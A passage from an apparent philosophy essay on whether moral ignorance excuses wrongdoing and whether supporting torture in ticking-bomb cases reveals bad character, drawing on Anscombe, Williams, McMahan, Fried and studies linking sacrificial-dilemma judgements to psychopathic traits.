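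Mason's account of objective blame draws on an example of Rosen's. Kleinbart tells a story at a dinner party that upsets his wife, and he doesn't notice because he doesn't care much about her. He knows he tends to be inattentive and tries hard to make up for it. Rosen thinks it would be unfair to blame him, since he has done nothing deliberately wrong. Mason replies that his wife can still blame him for being a husband who doesn't love her. If she discovered that a slow poison had destroyed his love, she might pity him instead. Mason thinks a damaging upbringing can have the same effect, because it leads us to see the person as a victim. On this account, Irene deserves ordinary blame, while Felix deserves only objective blame, and less of it once we know about the town he grew up in.

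In *Replies to Driver, Johnson King and Markovits*, Mason (2024) applies ordinary blame to more people. Most people who are ignorant of a moral truth "should have known better", meaning that their own basic beliefs point towards a better answer, which they would have found if they had tried harder. Mason stresses that they are not monsters. An otherwise wonderful aunt may be a bit homophobic, for example. Ruth and Martin clearly share a basic moral outlook, so this account applies to whichever is wrong. But it is hard to be confident that either would have reached the right answer about the captive by trying harder.

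In *Excuse without Exculpation* (2020), Sliwa argues that excuses come in degrees, just as a migraine is a better excuse for missing a party than a slight headache. Sliwa thinks both sides have wrongly assumed that an excuse either removes blame completely or does nothing. When people do wrong, they acquire duties to apologise and make amends, and others gain the right to be angry or to stop trusting them. Sliwa calls these changes the wrong's "normative footprint". An excuse makes the footprint smaller without necessarily removing it.

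To test whether moral ignorance has this effect, Sliwa imagines a journalist, Anna, who is about to travel to a war zone and wonders whether she may mislead her family about it. She asks a friend with good judgement, who wrongly says that she may. We can compare three versions of what happens next:

- Anna follows the bad advice and deceives her family, honestly believing that this is permissible.
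- The friend gives her the right advice, and Anna deceives her family anyway.
- Somebody drugs Anna, and she deceives her family during a psychotic episode.

Sliwa thinks Anna's family may resent her more in the second version than in the first, so Harman must be wrong that moral ignorance makes a wrong worse. But Anna still owes them an apology in the first version, while insisting on one would be inappropriate in the third. So Rosen must also be wrong that blameless moral ignorance removes all blame.

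The argument against Harman is more convincing than the argument against Rosen. Rosen accepts that people should apologise for wrongs they did in ignorance but denies that they are therefore to blame. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would expect him to feel worse than a bystander, and perhaps to speak to the parents, but we would not blame him. Sliwa accepts that her view has surprising results in such cases. In one of Rosen's examples, an investigator called Goldberg examines the evidence scrupulously and accuses an innocent man whom a colleague has framed. Sliwa thinks even Goldberg is partly to blame, though much less than if he had been careless. Many people would say only that he should regret what happened and help to put it right.

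Sliwa also gives a reason to be careful about our reactions to Felix. Psychologists have found that people struggle to ignore what they know when they predict how less informed people will behave. It is obvious to us that Felix should not torture suspects on thin evidence, so we may not really believe that it isn't obvious to him. Our anger at him may therefore come from a suspicion that he knew it was wrong.

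### JoJo, a torturer's son

*Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (Wolf 1987) gives the best-known example of someone like Felix. JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country. He spends his childhood at his father's side, takes him as a model and grows up to send people to prison, death or the torture chamber on a whim. Nobody forces him to do this, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he answers with an emphatic yes.

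Wolf doubts that JoJo is responsible for what he does. His actions express his deepest values, but his childhood left him unable to tell right from wrong, which she regards as a kind of insanity. She extends this doubt in part to Nazis, slaveholders and male chauvinists whose societies gave them mistaken values they could not help having.

Wolf expected readers to share her judgement of JoJo. But Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) report in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* that their students needed a lot of coaching before they agreed. The two philosophers therefore ran an experiment in which three groups of 30 students rated a dictator's blameworthiness from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). One group read about a cruel dictator and learned nothing about his childhood. Another read about JoJo, whose country in this version was completely cut off from the outside world. In the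 third group's version, JoJo also spent a year in a developed country at age 21 and saw leaders who treated their people with respect.

A second experiment in *Huck vs. JoJo* (Faraci and Shoemaker, 2014) compared blame with praise. Between 83 and 85 people read each of four stories about Tom, a white racist who believes he has a duty to humiliate people who are not white. In two of the stories, Tom learned as a child to respect everyone equally but became a racist as an adult. In the other two, he grew up on an isolated island where people taught him racism. In each story, Tom sees a black man who has tripped and fallen. He either spits on the man, as his principles require, or helps him up against those principles, much as Huck protected Jim.

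| Experiment | What the person does | Upbringing good or not described | Bad upbringing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faraci and Shoemaker, 2010 | Has people tortured | Blame 5.80 | Blame 4.77, or 4.93 after a year abroad |
| Faraci and Shoemaker, 2014 | Spits on the man | Blame 6.68 | Blame 5.40 |
| Faraci and Shoemaker, 2014 | Helps the man up | Praise 4.28 | Praise 5.40 |

A bad upbringing reduced blame only slightly. None of the students thought JoJo was entirely blameless, and his year abroad made no significant difference. A bad upbringing also increased praise, which is surprising if ignorance simply makes people less responsible for what they do.

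Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that participants were responding to how hard it was for Tom to see what was right. They compare him to someone who has looked at the duck-rabbit drawing since childhood while everyone around him called it a duck. We would not think much less of him for missing the rabbit, and we would be impressed if he saw it. Similarly, people may blame Tom less for failing to see past his upbringing and admire him more when he does.

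However, the experiments do not isolate moral ignorance. Arpaly points out in *On Being "Blameless Among One's Contemporaries"* that the second experiment is more about upbringing. The Tom who had good teachers also rejected what they taught him, so participants may have judged him harshly for that choice. Even if most people would partly excuse JoJo, they could be wrong to do so.

### Slaveholders and the distant past

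Rosen's main example of blameless moral ignorance is a slaveholder in the ancient world. He knows that slaves are human beings like himself and thinks it is terrible luck to be a slave, but he believes that owning them is permissible. Nobody in his circle disagrees. Rosen thinks it would have taken extraordinary moral vision to see that slavery was wrong, and that it would be a mistake to be angry with him for lacking it.

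Mason asks us to notice how we feel when we imagine ourselves in a slaveholder's place. If a man waits for a bus because he hasn't heard that the drivers are on strike, we can easily say that we would have done the same. It is much harder to say that we would have whipped our slaves and sold their children. Perhaps we would have, and it is only luck that we didn't, but Mason concludes that we would then have been bad too. Moody-Adams warns that people who identify with slaveholders are tempted to excuse them as merely unlucky.

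Aristotle's defence of slavery is harder to excuse than the beliefs of Rosen's slaveholder. In the *Politics*, he claims that some people are slaves by nature because they cannot deliberate for themselves, so it is better for them to have a master. He also mentions people who thought slavery was unjust because it rested on force, so he had heard the objection. He might still have found it hard to take seriously in a society that depended on slaves. His mistake was also partly factual, since he was wrong about what enslaved people could do.

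Williams thought most Greeks did not share Aristotle's view. In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), he argues that they regarded slavery as necessary and being a slave as a misfortune, so they hardly asked whether it was just. He had argued earlier that it is often pointless to praise or condemn a way of life so remote that we could not adopt it, though he thought justice might be an exception. Miranda Fricker accepts that we can judge distant practices to be wrong, but thinks we should not blame people for failing to see what the moral thinking of their time gave them no way to see. If someone could have seen it only by an exceptional leap, she thinks we should be disappointed in them rather than blame them.

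A German judge in 1600 who ordered torture to obtain a confession was following ordinary criminal procedure. In 1631 the Jesuit priest Friedrich Spee, who had ministered to people condemned for witchcraft, published a book arguing that torture made innocent people confess. A judge who had read Spee and still ordered torture would have had less of an excuse than the judge in 1600.

Arpaly doubts that ignorance is the main reason why we judge people of the past leniently. She imagines Vera, a vegan who thinks that most of her friends know they should not eat meat and simply don't want to give it up. Yet Vera isn't angry with them and thinks some of them are wonderful people. Arpaly suggests that we often judge people by comparing them with a typical person of their time and place. We also find it hard to be angry about things we fully expect. If so, our calm about an ancestor's cruelty may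 be due to habit, and it does not show that the ancestor had a good excuse.

### Do people today have a similar excuse?

Hardly anyone with a view about torture today is as isolated as Felix or JoJo. Almost every government has accepted a legal ban on it, while many ordinary people think it is sometimes justified. Supporters and absolutists have therefore usually heard that others disagree with them, and cannot claim that nobody around them ever raised the question.

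But a person can know that others disagree without being able to tell who is right. Ruth and Martin have each heard the other's arguments and are still discussing them. More evidence would not settle their disagreement, because the facts of the ticking-bomb case are stipulated. If one of them is to blame for being wrong, it is probably not for failing to inquire. Rosen would excuse that person, and Sliwa would have to regard the excuse as strong. Harman could still blame them, but only for caring too little.

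People who are wrong about whether torture works may have a better or worse excuse, depending on how they formed their opinion. Arpaly calls a mistake honest if caring more about the right things would not have prevented it. Someone who heard from officials and trusted newspapers that torture produces accurate information could have believed it honestly.

Other factual mistakes are less innocent. Arpaly describes a man who refuses to believe that catcalls upset women because no study has shown it. Another man asks him whether we need a study to show that men dislike being punched. Someone who doubts that nearly drowning is agonising, and wants to see the research first, probably lacks more than information.

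An excuse can also weaken when a person meets evidence against their belief. In another of Arpaly's examples, Solomon grows up in a remote farming community where he never meets a woman who has studied science or philosophy, and he believes that women are worse than men at abstract thinking. This may start as an honest mistake, but if he still believes it after a few years of studying alongside women at a modern university, it has become a prejudice. Felix's upbringing would likewise excuse him less if he moved to a city where former prisoners spoke openly about what had happened to them.

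### A bad character that is nobody's fault

Even a complete excuse would not show that JoJo is a good person. If his father made him cruel, JoJo may not be to blame for it, but he is still cruel. Similarly, a man whose parents punished him whenever he trusted anyone may not be to blame for growing up suspicious, but his friends would be right to call him suspicious.

Mason discusses the real case of Robert Harris, who murdered two people in cold blood and showed no remorse, and whose childhood had been horrendous. Gary Watson pointed out that learning about Harris's childhood does not refute the judgement that he was bad, because it explains how he became bad. Mason agrees that someone can be bad without being blameworthy, but thinks that our judgement of Harris wavers when we learn how badly others had damaged him. We start to see him more as a product of his upbringing and less as an agent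 responsible for what he did.

Many people seem to waver in this way. Daigle and Demaree-Cotton (2021), in *Blame Mitigation*, gave 413 people a new version of the story in which Tom spits on the man, which said outright that Tom was a racist deep down and that "the real Tom is simply a very bad person". Participants still blamed him less if he had a bad upbringing, with an average rating of 6.05 compared with 6.68. They also thought he was less able to recognise that he was doing wrong, and were less inclined to agree that spitting on the man expressed his true self. The judgement about his true self explained more of the difference in blame. People apparently find it hard to believe that someone with a bad upbringing is bad deep down, even when they have just read that he is.

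That reluctance may be generous, but it confuses two questions. Whether Felix could have learned better matters a great deal when we are deciding whether to resent him or demand an apology, but much less when we are judging whether he is cruel or whether a prisoner would be safe with him. Irene is more to blame than Felix for what she doesn't know, but she may be less callous, since she could be avoiding the report because she would find it unbearable.

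A bad upbringing also doesn't always produce a bad character. Huck's teachers gave him a principle about slaves as false as anything Felix learned about prisoners, but when he had the chance to betray Jim, he couldn't do it. Felix has so far only signed papers in an office. If he went down to the cells and couldn't give the order, he would turn out to be more like Huck than JoJo.

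## Views that a good person would refuse to consider

Some philosophers think a good person would never regard torture as an option, so he wouldn't have to discover at the last moment that he can't give the order. On their view, Ruth went wrong as soon as she treated the case of the captive as an open question, whatever answer she then gave. Martin may have gone wrong too, since he has been weighing the same case with her.

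### Anscombe's "corrupt mind"

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the best-known statement of this view in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958). Two years earlier, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* recounts, she had publicly opposed Oxford's decision to give Harry Truman an honorary degree. She considered him a murderer for killing the civilians of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In her view, the English moral philosophers of her time could not rule out such acts, because they all thought that killing the innocent could be right if the consequences of not doing so were bad enough. She coined the word "consequentialism" for their outlook.

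Anscombe's main example is a court that punishes a man for something he clearly has not done. She calls this intrinsically unjust, meaning that no circumstances or expected consequences could make it just. Other acts are unjust only in normal circumstances. Destroying someone's machine, for instance, may not be unjust if blowing it up would divert a flood. She then says it is clear that a good man is a just man, and that a just man "habitually refuses to commit or participate in any unjust actions", even if he fears the consequences of refusing or hopes to gain something for himself or anyone else.

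Soon afterwards, Anscombe considers someone who "really thinks, in advance" that it is open to question whether we should completely rule out an act such as getting a court to execute an innocent person. She does not want to argue with him, because "he shows a corrupt mind".

The remark is less sweeping in context. "Really" seems to exempt people who are only playing devil's advocate. In a footnote to "in advance", Anscombe explains that someone who thinks this in the concrete situation is "merely a normally tempted human being". So on her view, a philosopher who calmly reaches this conclusion in an armchair is corrupt, but a minister who wavers under a terrible threat is not. Many people would judge them the other way round, since only the minister is in a position to hurt anyone. Anscombe presumably thinks fear explains the minister's wavering, while the philosopher has no such excuse.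 She also admits that no one in English philosophy, herself included, can yet give the full account of justice her argument needs.

In the footnote, Anscombe also discusses a case raised when she read the paper aloud, in which a government must execute an innocent man or face a hydrogen bomb war. She objects that such stories allow only compliance or open defiance, when a real government might pretend to comply and arrange for the man to escape. In a radio talk that Cremaschi quotes in *Anscombe on Consequentialism and Absolute Prohibitions*, she complained that whenever anyone calls a kind of action bad, somebody imagines a case where it prevents horrible suffering, "and that settles the question". She was sure that people who approve of bad acts in imagined cases become more willing to commit or praise similar acts without the desperate circumstances. She offered no evidence for this psychological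 claim.

Anscombe's remark may not apply to Ruth. Anscombe gives examples of what Jewish and Christian ethics forbid whatever the consequences, including killing the innocent, treachery and adultery. Torture is not among them, though the list is not meant to be complete, and the captive with the bomb is not innocent. She also allows people to ask whether a borderline act counts as murder or injustice. She says this may "stretch a point on the circumference" but will not destroy the centre. So Ruth can ask, on Anscombe's view, whether it is unjust to torture a guilty man to stop his own bomb. But if Ruth accepts that it is unjust and asks whether officers should do it anyway, she is the kind of person Anscombe refuses to argue with.

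The philosopher Brad Hooker complains that Anscombe's remark begs the question. It would if it were an argument against consequentialism, but she is explaining why she won't offer one. Forma de Vida's *Two Cases of Moral Corruption* points out that she did discuss views she thought corrupt, usually by drawing attention to what people had overlooked. The essay also takes her to mean that we should exclude corrupt people from consideration, but her sentence is about excluding the act.

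### Williams and Gaita on the unthinkable

In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), Bernard Williams describes people who find certain courses of action unthinkable. Usually the idea of acting in these ways never occurs to them, and they would think it dishonourable or absurd even to consider it.

Suppose two police officers are questioning a man who won't say where he has hidden a stolen car. One thinks of offering him a deal, talking to his sister or searching the local garages. The other also considers breaking the man's fingers, but decides against it because a doctor would notice. Neither officer hurts him, but most of us would much rather be questioned by the first. Even if the second had rejected the idea because it was wrong, it would still be worrying that he had considered it.

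Williams makes a related point in a later essay, using an example from the legal scholar Charles Fried. A man can save only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. If he saves her because she is his wife and because it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, Williams says he has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that the first reason was enough. Williams's criticism is about what moves the man during the rescue, and it doesn't rule out his asking afterwards whether he was right.

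Williams also thought some situations so monstrous that it would be insane to expect moral reasoning to give an answer, and insane or frivolous to spend time working out what one would do in them. This view differs from absolutism. Martin has an answer to the ticking-bomb case, but someone who followed Williams might think that Martin and Ruth are both wrong to look for one.

The philosopher Raimond Gaita argues in *Good and Evil* (1991) and later books that sane people do not debate certain moral questions. Someone who seriously wonders whether the earth is flat shows poor judgement, not an open mind, and Gaita thinks people can lack moral judgement in a similar way. He distrusts the ideal of the fearless thinker who will follow an argument anywhere. A good person who meets a clever argument for an evil conclusion may reasonably decide that something is wrong with it, even if they can't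 say what.

This explains why it isn't always dogmatic to refuse to debate something. But people's sense of what is beyond debate can be mistaken. Anscombe's list of forbidden things also includes sodomy, which many people today don't consider wrong. If opinion about torture is as divided as the surveys suggest, we can't identify the sane side by seeing what people are willing to discuss. Gaita could reply that a whole society can lose its judgement, which is true but doesn't help us identify the societies that have.

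### Does weighing an act show a lack of virtue?

We can set out the inference from considering torture to not being a good person in five steps:

1. A good person is just.
2. A just person has a settled refusal to do certain acts, whatever the consequences.
3. Torture is one of these acts.
4. Anyone who weighs an act, asking whether enough good could justify it, lacks a settled refusal to do it.
5. So anyone who weighs torture is not just, and is therefore not a good person.

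The fourth step is false if "weighing" includes discussing an act in a seminar. A man who has never considered being unfaithful to his wife can join a discussion of whether adultery is always wrong. He may conclude that it would not be wrong for a woman to sleep with a jailer if nothing else would save her husband from execution. This gives his own wife no reason to worry, though she might have one if he kept returning to the subject and his examples began to resemble his own life.

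However, Ruth has gone beyond discussing the question and concluded that officers may torture the captive, so her refusal to accept torture has a very narrow exception. Whether this counts against her depends on whether a just person's refusal has the same exception. If absolutism is true, a just person's refusal has no exceptions, and Ruth lacks something that a perfectly just person has. If McMahan is right that the bomber has made himself liable to torture, a just person would agree with Ruth. So a critic would have to show that her verdict is wrong before using this argument to show that she is not a good person.

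Even then, step 5 is too harsh, because someone who would refuse to torture in every situation she is likely to face has most of the settled refusal that Anscombe describes.

### Why torture might be beyond weighing

Anscombe could rely on religion to support absolute prohibitions. She describes a believer who says that injustice cannot really profit anyone, even when it seems to. The philosopher David McPherson asks whether such prohibitions can survive without divine law, and notes that Anscombe herself doubted that they could.

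In the essay *Heaven*, Charles Fried restates the case that he and his son, the philosopher Gregory Fried, made in *Because It Is Wrong* (2010). They hold that torture is always wrong, even if it would avert a disaster. In 1978 Charles Fried had thought it "fanatical" to refuse to kill an innocent person if that would save a whole nation, but he now says he was wrong.

One of his reasons is that it is hard to say how big a catastrophe must be to justify torture. We would have to decide how likely the explosion must be, whether saving one kidnapped child would be enough, and whether to torture the terrorist's child if the terrorist himself could withstand the pain. McMahan's argument from liability rules out torturing the terrorist's child, but it doesn't settle the other two questions.

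Fried also denies that torture is just a very great evil that only a very great good could outweigh. He compares absolute prohibitions to the frame around a picture. We weigh goods and evils against one another inside the frame, but the prohibitions are not among the things we weigh. If torture were merely very bad, we ought to torture one member of a gang of torturers to find the rest, since that would reduce torture overall. Fried thinks this reasoning misses the point of calling torture categorically wrong.

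The comparison explains what an absolute prohibition is, but not why torture should fall under one. Fried's reason is that we are valuable because we can choose our own ends. A soldier who kills an enemy stops him from achieving his aims, while a torturer keeps the victim alive and uses pain to destroy his ability to choose. An opponent could answer that death destroys this ability more completely, and that most people would rather suffer an hour of torture than die. Fried would have to reply that what the torturer is trying to do to the victim matters, as well as how much the victim loses.

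In "Torture and Positive Law" (2005), Jeremy Waldron calls the legal ban on torture an "archetype", a rule that expresses the spirit of a whole body of law, in this case its commitment not to govern people through brutality. He thinks that if lawyers start looking for ways around the ban, they will damage much else too. As Fried notes, this argument leaves open whether an individual could ever be morally justified in torturing someone. It gives government lawyers a good reason not to draft exceptions, but it gives Ruth and Martin little reason to end their conversation.

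David Luban worries more about the effect of discussing the imagined case at all. In "Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb" (2005), he argues that once opponents of torture admit they would allow it in that case, they have given up their principle and can only argue about the conditions, such as how many lives must be at stake and how sure the officers must be. He cites Williams on monstrous situations to support refusing to answer. The danger is real, but people who allow one exception don't always start bargaining over others. Someone who would lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding does not usually go on to reconsider every other lie.

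### Can a refusal be right if nobody may examine it?

Albie Sachs, a South African lawyer and later a judge, has more right than most people to refuse. The apartheid government's security forces tortured him, and he remembers their fingers prying his eyes open. When he gave the main address at a conference on torture, he told the other speakers that he couldn't attend their sessions because it would be "horrific" to discuss torture through invented situations.

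In *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy*, McMahan calls Sachs an unusually admirable man but disagrees with him. Sachs says there are some things human beings just don't do to one another. McMahan points out that a defender of apartheid could have said with equal sincerity that living as equals with black people was contrary to his society's core values. A pacifist could have said the same about using explosives against the Nazis. People's inability to contemplate something shows how firmly they reject it, but not whether they are right to. We have to examine the reasons for each refusal to distinguish Sachs's from the apartheid defender's.

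McMahan thinks imagined cases help with this because they remove details that might distract us. He asks us to suppose that Sachs's description of being tortured came instead from a jailer for the apartheid government. In this version, someone beat the jailer to find the keys to cells where his colleagues were torturing prisoners. McMahan's reaction to the passage then changes, which suggests that some of the passage's force comes from Sachs's innocence and the injustice of his torturers' cause.

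In another of McMahan's examples, an agent of a brutal regime has taken a prisoner to a small island and is torturing him with a device that causes agony from a distance. The prisoner's friends are on the shore and can't get a boat for an hour, but they have rifles and a device of the same kind. They can shoot the agent, disable him with pain for an hour, or do nothing. Most people would think it permissible to shoot him if that were the only way to stop the torture. McMahan argues that it must then be permissible to use the device, which would harm him less, and even wrong not to use it.

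An absolutist might say that this isn't torture, because the friends only want to stop the agent, not to break his will. McMahan doubts that this difference could place one act under an absolute ban and not the other. Fried might reply that this difference is exactly what matters. But an absolutist who gives this answer has learned something about what he is refusing to do, which he couldn't have learned by refusing to think about the case.

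McMahan also calls it irresponsible to refuse to discuss such cases. A soldier may one day face a situation where torture seems justified, and will need a way to tell whether it is. Anscombe could answer that giving soldiers criteria would make them more willing to believe their own case qualifies. McMahan has the same worry about legal exceptions, and it seems just as reasonable for moral ones. This is a good reason to be careful in training interrogators, but it hardly shows that a philosopher who discusses the question is corrupt.

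Anscombe herself writes that it must be good for anyone to think, "perhaps I am hopelessly wrong in some essential way". Martin can follow this advice without becoming any more willing to torture someone. He can ask whether his refusal is justified and still be certain that he won't abandon it during an interrogation.

### Kramer's absolute ban

In *Torture and Moral Integrity*, Kramer (2014) defends an absolute ban on torture while studying the extreme cases closely. He argues that the kinds of torture philosophers mostly discuss, including torture for information, are always wrong. He distinguishes two kinds of absolute duty, both of which apply in every possible situation. A strongly absolute duty is always more important than any duty that conflicts with it, whereas a weakly absolute duty may sometimes be less important than a conflicting one.

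Kramer thinks that the duty not to torture never lapses, but that on an extraordinarily rare occasion the duty to protect people from a catastrophe could outweigh it. Torture would then be the morally best course and still be wrong. If you break a promise to meet a friend for lunch to help an injured pedestrian, you do the best thing, but you still owe your friend an apology. But if Edward attacks Frank and Frank hits back in self-defence, using no more force than he needs, Frank has broken no duty to Edward. McMahan in effect treats the bomber like Edward, while Kramer treats him more like the friend, although officials who tortured him would owe him far more than an apology.

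Kramer is an absolutist, but he might fail Anscombe's test because he does not completely exclude torture from consideration. It would be strange to conclude that he takes torture less seriously than someone who has never thought about it.

We can also use his distinction to ask Ruth what she and Martin disagree about. If she thinks the officers would owe the captive nothing afterwards, she disagrees with Martin about whether torturing him would be wrong at all. If she thinks they would have wronged him terribly, she agrees with Martin about that but disagrees about whether the officers should do it anyway.

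### What a charge of vice has to prove

Moral error theorists believe that moral claims are never true, so they deny even that torturing children for fun is wrong. If a view alone could disqualify someone from being a good person, we might expect this one to.

Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau argue that some moral claims, such as that it is wrong to slaughter people for recreation, are true simply because of the concepts they contain. This implies that error theorists don't fully understand their own moral concepts, which Stephen Ingram thought implausible. Kyriacou (2017), in *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency*, replied that error theorists grasp such truths intuitively but resist them when doing philosophy. He suggested that they might resist because of intellectual vices, such as a narrow-minded attachment to theories that admit as few kinds of thing as possible. But he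 denied that error theorists are bad people, and said they may often be better than their opponents.

In *Are Moral Error Theorists Intellectually Vicious?*, Ingram (2018) doubts even this limited charge. He says the error theorists he knows are lovely. Following Ian James Kidd, he distinguishes a robust charge of vice, which has adequate evidence, from a rhetorical one, which is no better than name-calling.

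To support the charge of narrow-mindedness, Kyriacou would first have to show that error theorists have made some intellectual mistake. He could not assume that the claims they deny are true, because that is what the two sides disagree about. He would also need evidence that error theorists are narrow-minded elsewhere, for example in their views about consciousness or numbers. Defending error theory when someone attacks it would not be evidence of this, since people normally defend their own theories. Because Kyriacou wants to explain why anyone accepts error theory, the charge has to fit everyone who might. But Ingram points out that a person could be an error theorist about morality while believing that consciousness is not part of the natural world.

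A critic who calls Ruth corrupt also needs evidence besides her verdict, and he can't assume that torture is always wrong. It would count against her if she enjoyed stories about prisoners suffering, or became less concerned about innocent suspects whenever an official mentioned security. If he thinks the verdict alone proves corruption, he must explain people like Nadia, who accepts torture with horror and hopes to be wrong.

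Anscombe could reply that being open to injustice is itself the corruption, so she isn't using a hidden vice to explain anyone's opinion. She would then need no evidence of the vice elsewhere, but she would still have to show that the act is unjust and that leaving the question open is a fault. We would also learn nothing more about how a person treats others from her calling them corrupt.

The comparison with error theorists doesn't clear Ruth completely. They deny that any act is wrong, but this may make no difference to how they think anyone should treat a child, whereas her verdict is about what officers may do to a man. Still, if error theorists can be good company and kind to children, we can't judge someone solely on the fact that they hold a shocking theory.

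### The charge of caring about clean hands

People accuse absolutists too. If Martin would let thousands die rather than allow officers to torture one guilty man, he may seem to care more about clean hands than about the victims. Fried considers this charge through Thomas Eakins's painting *The Gross Clinic*, in which a surgeon operates in front of an audience and one squeamish onlooker hides his eyes. A leader who can't bring himself to order torture may be unfit to govern, just as a surgeon who can't bear the sight of blood is unfit to operate.

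Fried answers that a nation that saves itself through inhumanity is no longer a decent democracy, just as patients who live because their doctor killed another man for his organs survive as "cannibals". This comes close to conceding the charge, because it makes the refusal sound like a concern with what we would become. Many people in the city might rather live in a country with something to be ashamed of than die.

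He does better later in the essay, where he says that even talk of affirming our humanity "almost misses the point", since it implies that people refuse to torture in order to affirm it. Williams made a similar distinction when he discussed what he called moral self-indulgence. A person can fairly be accused of self-indulgence if he is thinking mainly about his own integrity rather than about the person he refuses to harm. The accusation is fair to Greta, who wants to keep her record clean, but not to Tomas, who is thinking of the captive. We can't tell from Martin's verdict alone which of them he resembles.

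But even if Martin resembles Tomas, other people will suffer for his principle. Fried admits that absolute prohibitions may impose "great, even final, costs to oneself and others". Someone who would rather die than torture anyone suffers the consequences himself, but when an official refuses to torture the captive, they fall on the people in the city, whom nobody has asked. Those people had no right to be saved by torture if absolutism is true, but if it is false, they may die because of his mistake. Martin therefore owes it to them to think hard about whether he is right, which he can't do if he believes that no decent person would ask.

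## What support for torture shows about its supporters

Ruth's verdict could be a sign that something is wrong with her, even if there is nothing wrong with holding it. People who accept torture may be more callous, cruel or prejudiced on average than people who reject it. If they are, her answer is some evidence about her character. The strength of this evidence depends on who else gives the same answer, which psychologists can measure.

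What support for torture shows about its supporters does not depend on whether they are right. If McMahan is right about the bomber, Ruth's verdict is true, but callous people could still be more likely than kind people to hold it.

### How much one answer can tell us

The diagnostic value of an opinion is how much learning that someone holds it should change our estimate of their character. It depends on how much more common the opinion is among people with a certain trait than among everyone else. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 people in a town are callous, meaning that other people's suffering hardly moves them.

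| Opinion | Callous people who hold it | Other people who hold it | Chance that a holder is callous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers may torture in the ticking-bomb case | 70 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 70 / 430 = 16% |
| Officers may torture captives as a punishment | 30 of 100 | 27 of 900 | 30 / 57 = 53% |

A randomly chosen person in the town has a 10% chance of being callous. That chance rises only to 16% if they accept torture in the ticking-bomb case, because so many people who aren't callous accept it too. Fewer callous people think officers may torture captives as a punishment, but that opinion is much stronger evidence of callousness because hardly anyone else holds it.

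What we already know about the person also matters. Ruth's friends have seen how she treats sick relatives and difficult neighbours, and might put the chance that she is callous at 2%. Applying the same rates to her verdict would raise their estimate to about 3%. A stranger who knew only her verdict would put it at 16%, and neither estimate would be a mistake.

An opinion that most people hold cannot be strong evidence of a rare trait. In *Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture*, Hassner (2022) asked 254 American adults about a suspect who knows something about a coming terrorist attack and won't talk. About 76% favoured keeping him awake during the interrogation to make him more likely to cooperate. If 10% of people were callous and all of them agreed, only about 13% of those who agreed would be callous. Among Republicans, 92% agreed, so a Republican's agreement would be even weaker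 evidence of callousness.

Some of these people may not have thought they were approving torture. *Measuring Support for Torture*, a paper on how pollsters word their questions, makes the general point that we can't tell what people think of torture from their approval of a technique unless we know whether they believe the technique causes extreme suffering.

### Killing one person to save several

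Much of the research on callousness is about a related question, whether to kill one person to save several others. Bartels and Pizarro (2011), in *The mismeasure of morals*, gave 208 students 14 such dilemmas, none of which involved torture. In one, a runaway train will kill five workmen unless you push a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. In another, you are hiding in a cellar from soldiers who will kill everyone there if they hear a baby crying, and you must decide whether to smother the baby.

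The students also said how far they agreed with statements such as "I like to see fist-fights", from a scale of psychopathic traits, including low empathy, callousness and thrill-seeking. Those who were more willing to sacrifice one person tended to score higher on this scale, with a correlation of .38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Willingness to sacrifice also correlated with Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative attitude to other people (.35), and with a feeling that life is meaningless (.21).

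The .38 correlation uses each student's average answer to all 14 dilemmas. For single dilemmas, the correlation with psychopathic traits ranged from .06 to .37, and for the footbridge it was .20. Ruth has given only one answer, so the single-dilemma correlations are more relevant to her. Even among students who scored high on psychopathic traits, only a minority favoured sacrifice overall.

Bartels and Pizarro suggest that people may accept such sacrifices for at least two reasons. Some have little aversion to causing a death, while others have thought carefully and want to save as many people as possible. Earlier studies had found that more deliberative people also tended to favour sacrifice. Someone's answers alone don't show which reason they had. Bartels and Pizarro add that we can't determine whether a theory is correct from the character of its supporters.

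Several earlier studies of offenders and psychiatric patients had found no reliable link between psychopathy and these judgements. Bartels and Pizarro suggest that those participants may have tried to seem normal because they feared their answers would affect their treatment or imprisonment. That is plausible, but the difference in results is still a reason not to assume that a finding about students holds for everyone.

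The link did appear again in the first study in Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*. In a sample of 194 American adults, willingness to sacrifice one person correlated at .29 with psychopathic traits. The participants also judged dishonest conduct at work, such as that of an underpaid executive who pads his expenses by about $3,000 a year. Leniency about such conduct correlated with psychopathic traits more strongly, at .58. So a critic who suspected Ruth of being callous would probably learn more by asking her about dishonesty at work than about sacrificing one person to save others. The executive cheats for his own benefit, whereas someone who pushes the stranger may be trying to save the five workmen.

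### Readiness to harm and concern for everyone

Utilitarianism can require people to harm one person to help many. It also requires them to make large sacrifices for strangers, because it counts everyone's happiness equally. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) presents a questionnaire that measures people's agreement with these two requirements separately. One of the four statements about harm is that it is permissible to torture an innocent person if necessary to get information that would stop a bomb from killing hundreds. The statements about impartial concern include one that it is wrong to keep money we don't really need if it could do a lot of good elsewhere.

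The researchers gave the questionnaire to 282 adults and compared their answers with other measures:

| Measure | Correlation with accepting harm | Correlation with impartial concern |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic traits | .30 | .09 (not significant) |
| Sympathy for other people | −.16 | .33 |
| Identifying with all humanity | −.19 | .33 |
| Share of an imagined $100 bonus given to charity | .03 (not significant) | .40 |

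The correlation between the two attitudes was only .14. People who would harm one person to save many were, on the whole, no more willing than anyone else to give up an imaginary bonus for people in poor countries. That counts against the idea that they were simply more devoted to the general good.

But the people who accepted harm differed in their impartial concern, which includes how much they thought people should do to help strangers. Kahane and colleagues classed 97 participants as high on accepting harm. About half of these (50) were also high on impartial concern, compared with 67 of the other 185.

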